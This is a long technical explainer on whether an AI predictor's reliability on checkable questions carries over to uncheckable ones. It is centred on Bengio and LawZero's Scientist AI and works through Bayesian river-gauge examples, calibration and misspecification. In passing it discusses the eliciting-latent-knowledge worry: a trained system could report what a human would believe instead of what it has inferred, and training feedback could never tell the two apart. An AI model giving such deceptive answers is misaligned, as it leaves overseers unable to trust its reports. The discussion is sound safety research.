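# The shared-mechanism argument for trusting an AI's answers to questions nobody can check

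## What it means to check a predictor's answers

The shared-mechanism argument, from the field of AI safety, is roughly that if an AI system arrives at all of its answers in the same way, and the ones people can check turn out well, then people have some reason to trust the answers nobody can check. Most of the discussion is about systems that give probabilities. An example is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the research organisation LawZero. Its central component takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this with the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05.

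A question is a *checked query* if someone can compare the answer with an observation, a computation or a proof. Whether it rains in Montreal on a given day is a checked query, because anyone there can see. So is a conjecture that a mathematician later proves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction in the training data. It treats direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have run, and proven statements as facts, and everything else as a record that someone said something.

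An *unchecked query* goes to the same system, but nobody can check its answer, or not in time to matter. Sometimes this is because the subject can't be observed. Bengio and colleagues put the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents in this category, and hold that the best anyone can generally do is infer their probability. In other cases, acting on the answer prevents the event that would have tested it. LawZero describes a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm on the designers' list. The surrounding software therefore withholds the figure. No harm can then follow from its release, whether or not 30% was a good estimate, so even many such cases would provide no record of how accurate these estimates are.

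Whether a query counts as checked depends on who is asking and what instruments they have. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but could not confirm it until Johann Gottfried Galle found the planet with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. Queries that were once uncheckable can therefore become checkable, though Friedl and colleagues doubt that this will ever happen for every fact of interest.

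### The river and its gauge

A small example introduces the probability theory. On any day a river is high with probability 0.2. A gauge reports the river's level to an office. With probability 0.1, regardless of the river's level, the gauge is faulty and reads "high"; otherwise it reads correctly. The people in the office see only the reading.

The state of the river and the condition of the gauge are *latent variables*: they help to explain the reading, but nobody in the office observes them. The figures 0.2 and 0.1 are *prior* probabilities, the ones the office holds before the day's reading comes in. A *likelihood* is the probability of the reading under some assumption about the latent variables. If the river is high, the gauge reads "high" for certain, faulty or not. If the river is low, it reads "high" only when faulty, so the likelihood is 0.1. The overall chance of a "high" reading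 is therefore

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability that the river is high once the reading is in. It divides the part of the 0.28 that comes from a high river by the whole:

0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

Out of 1,000 days, the river is high on 200, and the gauge reads "high" on all of them. The river is low on the other 800, but on 80 of those the gauge is faulty and reads "high" anyway. That makes 280 "high" readings, 200 of them correct. The gauge is faulty on 100 of those 280 days (the 80 low days and 20 of the high ones), so a "high" reading also raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 36%.

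Anybody in the office can check the 28% by keeping a log for a year. They should expect about 102 "high" readings, and if they count 180, something in the assumptions is wrong. They cannot check the 71% without a second log, of the river itself, which they do not have. Yet a single calculation gives both numbers, and the 28% is the denominator in the formula for the 71%. Much of the appeal of the shared-mechanism argument comes from cases like this.

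Friedl and colleagues give an example similar to the faulty gauge. The anemometer at a weather station jams and shows "no wind" from then on. A capable system that learns of the jam stops repeating the reading and answers from the prior probability of wind, or from the other instruments' readings.

The office starts with its 0.2 and 0.1 already in hand. A system that has to learn about the world from data is uncertain about such figures too, and about which variables matter in the first place, so it needs a prior over whole theories. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the Scientist AI design, the prior of a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. The posterior weight of a theory is then proportional to its prior times the likelihood of the data under it, and the answer to a question is an average over theories:

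probability of the answer = sum over theories of (posterior weight of the theory) × (probability of the answer under that theory).

Bengio and colleagues write P_0 for the prior, P_n for the posterior after n observations, and P* for the true distribution of the world, which nobody can access. P_n is what a perfect reasoner would believe given the evidence. It can still be wrong about the world if there is too little data or the prior is bad.

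### Calibration

One day's outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. If the office gives a "high" reading a probability of 0.28 and the gauge reads "high", the forecast has not failed. People therefore check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. In the standard example, repeated by Gopalan and Hu (2025) in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. They point out that the test has to be indirect because nobody ever sees the true probability for a given day, only whether it rained. Real records look like the one in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which compared language models' probabilities for football results with the actual results. The curves broadly followed the line of perfect calibration but departed from it in several ranges.

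Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If the river is high on 20% of days, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance every day without checking the gauge is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell one day from another. Gopalan and Hu point out that always predicting the average satisfies the definition of calibration. They add that calibration holds on average over a population and can fail for a small part of it. If the gauge breaks mostly in winter, for example, the 28% may be accurate over the year but far off in January. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) treats the claim that a model is calibrated as incomplete unless it specifies what was checked and under which conditions.

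The 71% is also either calibrated or not, depending on whether the river is high on 71% of the days with a "high" reading. This is a fact about the river even if nobody keeps the second log. So reliability on unchecked queries is a clear idea, and only the tally is missing. Even a tally would cover only the past. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) asks why predictions that have been calibrated so far should stay that way, and the question applies to tomorrow's gauge reading too. Trusting the next checked answer already requires induction, and the shared-mechanism argument extends that induction to answers nobody can check.

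### Three things called "the procedure"

The argument turns on one procedure producing both kinds of answer, and people use the word "procedure" for three different things.

One is the *target*, which here is exact Bayesian updating. It is a mathematical calculation with a definite answer, whether or not any machine carries it out. The river example takes two lines of arithmetic, but for almost any larger problem, no computer can finish the calculation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet if it rains is easy to state, but the probability that it has rained, given wet grass, depends on every other way for grass to get wet (snow, sleet, a neighbour's sprinkler), and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors left unstated.

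*Amortized inference* does most of the calculation in advance, which *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes as a way to answer a wide range of queries quickly later. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) contrasts it with "memoryless" algorithms, which need as much computation to answer the same question twice as to answer two different questions. Usage varies, but under a strict definition in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025), the system must approximate the posterior directly, with no further training and no extra algorithm when the question arrives. To train a network this way for the river, a programmer would simulate many thousands of days from the priors, give the network each day's reading, have it output the probability that the river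 is high, and score that probability against the simulated river. Under a suitable scoring rule, such as the logarithm of the probability assigned to the river's true state, the answer with the best average score after a "high" reading is exactly 0.71.

Such training produces the *trained function*, a rule that assigns a number to each query. Bengio and colleagues call it Q. It only approximates the target. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (Parnell, Inger and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of the gap. Ecologists estimate what an animal has eaten from chemical traces in its tissue, and the usual Bayesian software takes minutes to hours for each dataset. Parnell and colleagues trained networks for about two days each, after which an estimate took under a second, more than 3,000 times faster. On 400 simulated datasets, the networks were on average 3% to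 4% less accurate than the slow method for the usual versions of the model, and their 95% intervals contained the true diet 96% to 97% of the time.

They could make that comparison because they had simulated the diets and so knew them. They didn't know the diets of the real geese and wolves in their examples, so they could only measure how far the network's answers were from the older software's. The package doesn't include a way to check the approximation on an individual dataset. They also tested both methods on data that violated the statistical model's assumptions, for instance by including outlying animals. These tests separate two sources of error. When the model is wrong, even a perfect calculation from it can mislead, and the network can then add its own error. In one design with badly behaved measurement errors, the network was up to 13% less accurate than the slow method.

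The remaining sense is the *mechanism*, the internal computation by which a network turns a particular input into its answer. Neither the target nor the trained function determines this computation. *Position* (2025), which argues for networks of the kind Parnell and colleagues use, describes them as approximating the Bayesian prediction directly, without forming a posterior over latent variables. Two networks could both return 0.28 for the reading and 0.71 for the river, one by multiplying and dividing as above and the other by recalling stored numbers. They would be the same function with the same target on these queries, and only a new query, such as one about another gauge with its own fault rate, would show that they compute their answers differently.

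### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the shared-mechanism argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One procedure produces the system's answers to both checked and unchecked queries (the sameness premise).
2. That procedure has been reliable on checked queries (the record premise).
3. A procedure that is reliable on checked queries is reliable on unchecked queries as well (the carry-over premise).
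4. Therefore the system's answers to unchecked queries are reliable.

The conclusion follows if "procedure" means the same thing throughout the argument, but sometimes it doesn't. It is easiest to accept that checked and unchecked answers come from the same procedure when the word refers to the mathematical target, since Bayes' rule divides 0.2 by 0.28 whether or not anyone walks down to the river. But the track record belongs to the trained network, because people check its outputs and not a theorem. Anyone who relies on both still has to show that the network stays close to the mathematics on the unchecked queries too.

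Bengio and colleagues accept all three premises in some form because their training has a single target for every query, though they claim less about unobservable matters than about observable ones. Someone who objects that a uniform procedure can be more accurate on some questions than on others accepts sameness and the record but rejects carry-over. Other assumptions about the river and the gauge would also produce "high" readings 28% of the time, but with a different figure for the river.

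A separate objection is that the same mechanism may not produce both the answers people can check and the ones they can't, or at least that a good record doesn't show that it does. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe two systems that answer every training question identically, although one reports its own picture of the situation and the other reports what a human would believe about it. They also expect real models to reason messily rather than by "a single well-defined procedure". Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even with perfect feedback, and say their results cover Scientist AI.

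The two constructive proposals accept that reliability carries over from checkable to uncheckable questions if the same mechanism answers both, but they differ in how to ensure that the mechanism is the same. One is to inspect the computation behind each answer and trust the answer only if it came from the mechanism that people have already vetted. The other is to use explicit code that combines probabilities by fixed rules and draws on a separate model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) discusses such world models, including some that language models would write as readable programs for people to audit. The code treats every query alike, and whether reliability carries over depends on how good the world model is.

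## The case for trusting one Bayesian predictor on every question

Bengio came to this argument by thinking about harm. Before an AI system takes an action, somebody should estimate whether it could kill people, without trying it. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio proposed using one neural network both to suggest actions and to check them. The network would approximate the posterior over theories of the world. The system would search for any plausible theory under which a proposed action causes serious harm, and reject the action if it found one.

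Sharing a network helps here because a theory used to plan an action is also available for predicting the damage. But both uses then have the same blind spots. If the network puts almost no weight on a theory that deserves a lot, that theory is missing from both the suggestions and the safety check. Bengio considers this the most serious kind of error. Too much weight on a bad theory mostly makes the system overcautious, and training can correct it, but samples from the network will hardly ever contain a theory it has missed. His remedy was to search more widely during training and include the theories in the scientific literature, so that the network would miss only theories that people had also missed.

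In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* separated a world model, which generates theories, from a network that answers questions and can learn from data simulated under those theories. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published in November 2025, Bengio addressed questions about things nobody observes. Bengio and colleagues turned these ideas into definitions and proofs in their 2026 paper, where they call the trained network Q the *Predictor*.

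### Facts and claims in the training data

The Predictor learns from much the same text as an ordinary language model, but software first rewrites every record as either a fact or a *communication act*, which states that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting *contextualization*. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it.

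If the rewriting goes well, every record in the training data is true, even though many of the claims inside the records are false. The method also handles sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" does have a truth value. Bengio and colleagues treat contested moral claims the same way, and they promise accuracy only for claims that have a definite truth value.

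Users can ask the Predictor what someone would say and get a prediction of human speech, much as they would from a language model. They can also ask a question in the factual form, which requests the probability that a statement is true. The case for the Predictor depends on the factual form keeping its meaning in subjects where the training data contain almost no facts. Mathematics and laboratory science supply plenty of facts, but nearly every record about history, politics or people's motives is a claim, and the claims often contradict each other.

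### Explaining why somebody wrote something

Bengio and colleagues try to close this gap by requiring training to include "X is true" among the latent variables it considers as explanations for any record that A wrote X. Other explanations might be that A was joking, or that A belongs to a group whose members all repeat X. A second trained model, the *Explainer*, proposes these explanatory statements, and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. Training therefore forces the Predictor to assign a probability that each claim is true, even where the data contain only claims.

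The river from the previous section shows what this involves. Suppose three villagers write that the river is high. The prior is 0.2 as before, and each villager would write this with probability 0.9 if the river is high and 0.1 if it is low. If they wrote independently, the posterior is

(0.2 × 0.9³) / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.995.

If two of them copied the third, only one report counts, and the posterior is 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69. Repetition alone adds no evidence, which is why the records include the source, venue and date. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the model would not treat the Earth as flat even if many people said it was. Given everything else known about the planet, a better explanation for their claims is that they belong to a group that shares a false belief.

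The Explainer also helps when a user asks a question. No computer can average over every unstated circumstance, so the Explainer picks out a few that matter. Asked whether a town will flood, it might propose the statement "the dam holds". If the Predictor gives that a probability of 0.9, and gives a flood 0.02 if the dam holds and 0.6 if it fails, the answer is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078.

In practice the system would sample many sets of such statements and average the results. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful, untrusted prover. A misleading suggestion from the Explainer does little damage if the Predictor scores it correctly, so only the Predictor needs to be trusted.

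### One language for the seen and the unseen

In a conventional statistical model, a variable gets its meaning from examples in which someone observed its value. A variable that nobody has observed may be useful to the model, but users don't know what it represents. Bengio proposes to name every variable with a sentence. "The river is high" can then be a measurement, a claim in somebody's letter, and an unobserved explanation of the letter. Because new sentences can be built from familiar words, he expects the network to handle properties of the world that never appeared in training, as language models already do to some extent.

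The network might still not use the sentence as people do. Bengio and colleagues answer with *semantic anchoring*, the idea that a statement's connections to other statements pin down its meaning. "The river is high" has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with gauge readings, with reports from many authors, and with the falsity of "the river is low". If the network gave the sentence some private meaning, it would need extra machinery to keep all these connections intact. Because training favours short descriptions, it would favour the private meaning only if that meaning predicted the data well enough to make up for the added length.

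The argument is plausible for statements with many connections to measurements, but weaker for statements about intentions, which connect to measurements mostly through what people say. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, he picked this one. He said the meaning of a latent variable might drift, and that he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the network uses such statements the way an ordinary language model does.

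### A target with one right answer

Many networks can fit the same data equally well and still disagree about cases outside it. Ordinary training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily, which Bengio regards as a source of confident errors. The 2026 paper therefore requires a training objective that gives a perfect score only to P_n. Q must score worse if it differs from P_n on even one query in the family it covers, including queries about things nobody can observe.

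Training can penalise a wrong answer about something nobody has observed, as the river example shows. After a "high" reading, prior times likelihood is 0.2 for a high river and 0.08 for a low one, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If the network returns 0.5 for each, the ratio is wrong, and training can correct it even though nobody has looked at the river or calculated the denominator in Bayes' rule. The only probabilities that have the right ratio and sum to one are about 0.71 and 0.29.

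*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends training methods of this kind. It claims that more computing power keeps improving the network even without new data, because the network learns to match a calculation rather than a stock of human answers. The paper acknowledges that researchers have so far tried these methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions. Training also corrects the network using the priors and likelihoods, never observations of what it is predicting, so a mistake in those figures carries directly into the answer.

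The strongest reason to think that one procedure answers both checked and unchecked queries is that the same rule determines the right answer to both, and the same score penalises departures from it. But training may not find the best answer, even if there is only one. A network with a good but imperfect score may still make errors on any query, including unchecked ones.

Training must also never reward an answer for what happens after people receive it, so nothing in the objective favours a convenient answer over an accurate one. With a further assumption about training, Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained ones with similar scores, and the second is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue, but do not prove, that this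 product is small.

### From past events to future ones

Questions about harm usually concern the future, for which there are no data. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by requiring *past-future mechanism sharing*. They define a causal mechanism as a function that determines a variable from its direct causes and an element of chance. It is a feature of the world, or of a theory about the world, not of the computation inside the network. For every future variable, there must be a past variable with exactly the same function. For example, if rain in the hills raised the river according to some rule in 2020, the same rule must hold in 2030.

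New data may change which rule looks right, but the rule itself doesn't depend on the date. So whatever the Predictor has learned about the rule from past floods, including how uncertain it is, carries over to future ones. This answers the previous section's question of why predictions that have been good so far should stay good, but only by requiring that the rule not depend on the date, which nobody derives from anything more basic.

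The paper motivates the requirement with the laws of physics, which apply throughout time and space. But the variables are statements in ordinary language, and many of the important ones concern events without close precedent. The first use of a new weapon obeys the same physics as everything before it, but nobody can predict from physics alone how governments will respond. The requirement helps only if the past contains the relevant mechanism at a level where the data provide evidence about it. If the data provide little evidence, P_n should give an uncertain answer, with its probability spread over several possibilities.

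### Turning an unobservable matter into a mathematical claim

So far the argument gives the Predictor a target for questions about things nobody can observe. Bengio and colleagues also want a reason to expect the Predictor to reach that target, so they change the question to one about the posterior probability itself. Suppose an official wants to know whether the gauge keeper intends to falsify the log. Nobody can observe the keeper's intention, but the prior, the data and Bayes' rule together fix its posterior probability. The statement "given all the data, the posterior probability that the keeper intends to falsify the log is below 0.05" is therefore true or false as a matter of mathematics.

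The same applies to the river. The statement "After a 'high' reading, the posterior probability of a high river is below 0.75" is true, since the posterior is about 0.71. A reasoner can deduce such statements, just as it can deduce theorems and program outputs. If a good Predictor becomes reliable on what it can deduce from its data, it should become reliable on these statements too, even if no human ever wrote one down. Bengio applies this approach to future harm. He would ask the system whether the probability of harm lies between, say, 0.9 and 0.95, rather than whether harm will occur.

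The device extends the argument to unobservable matters, but it delivers less than it may seem to. The new question about the river is a checked query, since anyone can do the division. The new question about the keeper's intentions has a definite answer, but it is checkable only in principle, because no computer can work out the exact posterior over every theory of human behaviour. Even if somebody obtained that answer, it would describe only what an ideal reasoner should believe about the keeper, who might still be planning to falsify the log.

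Since Q only approximates P_n, users need a margin for error. Let δ be the largest gap between them that a user has to allow for. If Q lies inside an interval and is more than δ from both ends, P_n lies inside it too. Suppose a system must block any action whose probability of harm is 0.05 or more, and δ is 0.01. If Q returns 0.03, P_n is between 0.02 and 0.04, so the action passes. If Q returns 0.045, P_n could be as high as 0.055, so the system should block the action even though 0.045 is under the limit.

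This argument depends on knowing δ. If the true gap can reach 0.03, an answer of 0.03 is compatible with a posterior of 0.06, and the action should not have passed. The paper allows for a small probability that the gap exceeds δ, states that more computation shrinks both, and leaves measuring the gap to future work. On small problems, such as the river example, researchers can compare Q with an exact calculation. On large problems, where no exact calculation exists, they would have to assume that the gap stays about the same. That assumption is the shared-mechanism argument applied to the size of the error. Bengio told Wiblin that the system would also estimate how far to trust its own answers and could reject questions on which it is unreliable. He has a method for training such estimates, but the formal guarantees don't depend on it, and nobody can check the estimates for questions whose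 answers can't be checked.

### Silence and false confidence

Bengio claims that the Predictor may fail to report something it could have worked out, but that people can rely on it when it is highly confident that a statement is true or false. His argument treats the Predictor as a classifier that outputs "true" when its probability is near 1, "false" when it is near 0, and "unknown" otherwise. The training examples are statements whose truth is certain, mostly ones that people could deduce with the methods and computers they had. A powerful network might learn to deduce much more, or it might return "unknown" for anything beyond what people could deduce. In the second case, its users miss out on some knowledge but are not misled.

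He thinks this is enough for safety, because a cautious operator treats "unknown" as a reason not to act. He grants that it does not fully solve the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a network to report everything it has inferred. Blocking whenever the answer is uncertain is a workable policy for a guardrail that vets another AI's actions, but it works less well where doing nothing is also dangerous, as in an emergency ward. Bengio and colleagues say such settings need a separate analysis.

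The 2026 paper formalizes this asymmetry as *epistemic caution*. With the tolerance set at 0.1, the Predictor fails on a query if Q is above 0.95 while P_n is below 0.90, or if Q is below 0.05 while P_n is above 0.10. The Predictor is cautious if the share of queries it fails on goes to zero as training continues. The short proof assumes that, for any fixed gap, the share of queries on which Q and P_n differ by at least that much goes to zero. Q and P_n differ by more than 0.05 on every failure, so the share of failures also goes to zero.

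Under this proof, needless doubt disappears along with false confidence if Q really approaches P_n. The asymmetry comes from the definition, which counts only false confidence as a failure. A network that answered 0.5 to every question would meet the definition perfectly and be useless. In the talk, the asymmetry rests on an informal expectation that a network which stops short of the right deduction will return "unknown" rather than a confident mistake. Bengio presents this as holding in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, but a network with limited training could fail in either direction.

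### What the authors prove and what they assume

Bengio and colleagues use "proposition" only for results that follow deductively from their definitions and requirements, and "claim" or "assumption" where the support is informal. The table lists the statements that matter for trusting unchecked answers.

| Part of the argument | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism sharing (Requirement 3.32) | Every future variable has the same causal mechanism as some past variable | Required; an assumption that causal laws don't change over time |
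| Single target (Requirement 3.34) | Only P_n gets a perfect training score | Required of the objective |
| Factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10) | With enough data, facts about the world play a central part in the leading theories of why people say things | Assumed; testers can inspect the Explainer's proposals and compare answers to factual questions with answers about what people claim |
| Adequate semantics (Assumption 4.11) | With enough data and computation, the Predictor does not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement | Assumed; testers can try paraphrases, translations, contradictions, and subjects with few recorded facts |
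| Convergence (Assumption 4.13) | On the queries people ask in use, Q approaches P_n, apart from a shrinking share of them | Assumed |
| Epistemic caution (Proposition 4.14) | Unwarranted confidence becomes vanishingly rare | Proved from Assumption 4.13 |
| Deducible statements (Proposition 4.16) | On observable statements deducible from the data, Q approaches the true, false or unknown verdicts of the ideal posterior | Proved, given the single target, informative data and enough computation |
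| Intervals (Claim 4.18) | Q plus a margin for error shows whether P_n lies in a given range | Argued from Assumption 4.13 |
| Accuracy (Claim 4.19) | The Predictor generalizes, covers the intended meanings and is cautious | Argued from Assumptions 4.11 and 4.13 |
| Rare failures (Remark 4.15) | After any finite amount of training, Q may still be overconfident on some unusual queries | Conceded |

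The proof depends mainly on the convergence assumption, which concerns the queries people put to the finished system. These need not resemble the queries used in training. The assumption is a mathematical form of the previous section's carry-over premise, that good performance in training extends to the questions asked in use. Readers who already accept that premise will find the rest of the proof easy, but the proof won't persuade anyone who doubts it. The paper's support for the assumption is the design itself, with its single target and shared language. This design makes convergence more plausible than it would be for a network trained to imitate people, but it doesn't establish it.

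Even if the assumption holds, it concerns only the share of queries on which the Predictor fails. Suppose the Predictor is badly overconfident on one query in 100,000. Over a million queries that makes ten failures, and we couldn't tell from the assumption which ten. Bengio and colleagues compare such cases to well-established scientific theories that fail under conditions nobody had tested before. They recommend wider margins where safety is at stake. The next objection is about whether the failures would cluster on exactly the questions that matter most.

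The Predictor's accuracy is also measured against P_n, not against P*, the true distribution of the world. Suppose the office by the river is certain that its gauge fails on 10% of days, when the real figure is 30%. The right probability of a high river after a "high" reading is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45. A Predictor trained on the office's assumptions returns 0.71, which is wrong but matches P_n exactly. The office should eventually notice, because the gauge would read "high" on 44% of days instead of 28%. In a single week, though, that means about three "high" readings instead of two, so the office could hardly detect the error that soon. Bengio and colleagues rely on a broad prior and increasingly informative data to bring P_n closer to the truth, and they require at least one theory under consideration to be correct. They call P_n honest even when it is mistaken, because it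 reflects what the evidence supports and serves no other aim.

LawZero similarly describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" in its press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper reports no experiments on a trained Predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics probably won't apply to the early prototypes, because they won't meet all its conditions, but that the prototypes could still be useful as guardrails. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article in a Canadian publication, still described the system as one that researchers were building.

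## The objection that a uniform procedure can be unevenly accurate

Suppose that training succeeds completely and Q equals P_n on every query. Real networks may fall well short of this, but the objection doesn't depend on their errors. Even if Bayes' rule produces every answer and the checked answers have an excellent record, the unchecked answers can still be badly wrong, as a small change to the river example shows.

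### An error that never shows in the log

The office still believes that its gauge is faulty on 10% of days, but it no longer knows how often the river is high and has to estimate this from the readings. If the river is high on a share r of days, the gauge should read "high" on a share

r + (1 − r) × 0.1.

In fact the gauge is faulty on 20% of days and the river is high on only 10%. The true share of "high" readings is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Under the office's assumption, this share is possible only if the river is high on 20% of days, so the office's estimate approaches 0.2 as the log grows.

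From then on, the office is perfectly calibrated on the readings, expecting "high" on 28% of days and seeing it on 28% of days. After a "high" reading, it gives a 71% chance that the river is high, when the right figure is 0.1 / 0.28, or about 36%. Over 1,000 days it would estimate 200 high-river days, twice the real number. But after a "low" reading its answer is exactly right, because a faulty gauge never reads "low".

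The office in the previous section also had the wrong fault rate, but it could have noticed, because its assumptions implied the wrong number of "high" readings. Here the estimate of the river's rate shifts to compensate for the mistake, so even a thousand years of readings would not reveal it.

This is *misspecification*, meaning that no hypothesis the reasoner considers is true. Every hypothesis the office considers assumes a fault rate of 10%. The resulting error can be larger than in the 71% case. An office that trusted its gauge completely would estimate the river's rate at 0.28 and be certain of a high river after every "high" reading. It would be wrong on 64% of those days while keeping the same perfect record on the readings.

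### Several explanations that fit equally well

The obvious remedy is to let the office consider other fault rates. But many combinations of river rate and fault rate produce "high" readings on exactly 28% of days:

| River is high | Gauge is faulty | Gauge reads "high" | River is high, given a "high" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% of days | never | 28% of days | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 71% |
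| 10% | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| never | 28% | 28% | 0% |

Combinations between these rows are also possible, so the log is compatible with any answer about the river. This is *non-identification*, in which several hypotheses fit all possible checked data equally well but disagree about an unchecked query. Unlike in misspecification, the true hypothesis may be among those under consideration, but the data can't single it out.

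Each reading has the same probability under both middle rows, so it multiplies their weights by the same number and the ratio between them never changes. If the office considers only these two rows and starts with equal weights, it gives the river a 54% chance of being high after a "high" reading, on the first day and on the millionth. If it starts with 90% of the weight on the 71% row, it answers 68%, and if it starts with 10% there, it answers 39%. The answer depends only on the prior, and a preference for short descriptions wouldn't help much, because the two hypotheses contain the same two numbers in swapped places.

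An answer of 54% is reasonable for someone who has no idea which row is true. But if a forecaster gave that answer every time, any measurements of the river would show that it was high on 36% of those days.

### Which hypotheses survive as data accumulate

A general result about Bayesian updating explains both cases. It uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts data that come from some other distribution. If P*(x) is the true probability of an observation x, and P_h(x) is its probability under hypothesis h, the divergence is

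D(h) = sum over x of P*(x) × log(P*(x) / P_h(x)).

It is zero when h gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. For a hypothesis under which the gauge reads "high" on 44% of days, when the truth is 28%, it is

0.28 × log(0.28 / 0.44) + 0.72 × log(0.72 / 0.56) ≈ 0.054,

using natural logarithms.

The divergence matters because each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The average logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their divergences. After n independent observations, the odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B are therefore typically around

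prior odds × e^(n × (D(B) − D(A))).

A hypothesis that predicts the correct 28% has a divergence of zero. If it starts at even odds against the 44% hypothesis, the odds in its favor will typically be about 230 to 1 after 100 days. When two hypotheses have equal divergence, the exponent is zero and neither gains a lasting advantage from the data.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses. The set may have more than one member, and the posterior need not converge within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that when a single hypothesis has the smallest divergence from the true distribution, the posterior shrinks towards it. They had proved a similar result in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional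 Bayesian statistics* (2006) for models too flexible for any finite list of parameters to describe. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the usual requirement, some prior weight near the closest hypothesis, isn't enough to guarantee this convergence when the model is wrong. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the usual smoothness conditions, but only for models and priors with a particular concave shape.

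In all these results, the observations x are the data the reasoner receives. For the office, these are gauge readings, and the river's level does not enter the formula. The theorems therefore guarantee good predictions of the readings, as far as the available hypotheses allow, but they guarantee nothing about the river's level.

More data can even make the answer about the river worse. Suppose the office considers only two hypotheses, both false:

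- A: the river is high on 20% of days and the gauge is faulty on 10%.
- B: the river is high on 10% of days and the gauge is faulty on 15%.

A predicts "high" readings on 28% of days, which is exactly right, and B predicts them on 23.5%. But B is much closer to the truth about the river. After a "high" reading, the true chance that the river is high is 36%. B puts it at 43% and A at 71%. The office starts with even odds between A and B, so it puts the chance at 58%. B's divergence is about 0.0054, so after 1,000 days the odds are typically around 220 to 1 in favour of A, and the office's answer has risen to 71%. Its forecasts of the gauge have improved, but its answer about the river has moved further from the truth.

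Misspecification doesn't always do this kind of damage. The 2006 paper shows that a Bayesian who fits a curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still find the right curve. But misspecification more easily makes the stated uncertainty wrong. In an example from the 2012 paper, a statistician estimates an average and assumes that the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the estimate still converges on the right average, but the statistician's 95% intervals contain that average only about 49% of the time, however many measurements there are.

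When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior can swing between them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a reasoner who thinks that a fair coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the odds are about a million to one for the 80% hypothesis if there were 55 heads, and about a million to one for the 20% hypothesis if there were 45.

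### A regression that failed on one test and passed another

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments use linear regression, which models an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. The standard version assumes the noise is equally large everywhere, but they simulated data for which this is false. For each data point, their program tossed a fair coin. On heads, the inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus noise.

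The Bayesian procedure averaged over models that used different numbers of inputs, up to 50 in one version and 100 in another. One available hypothesis used exactly the right four inputs with the right weights, and the points at zero lie exactly where it predicts. But as the data grew, the posterior moved towards models with more and more inputs. Averaged over 30 runs, the procedure predicted poorly and underestimated its errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. On data with uniform noise, the same procedure did very well, and the extra inputs did no harm.

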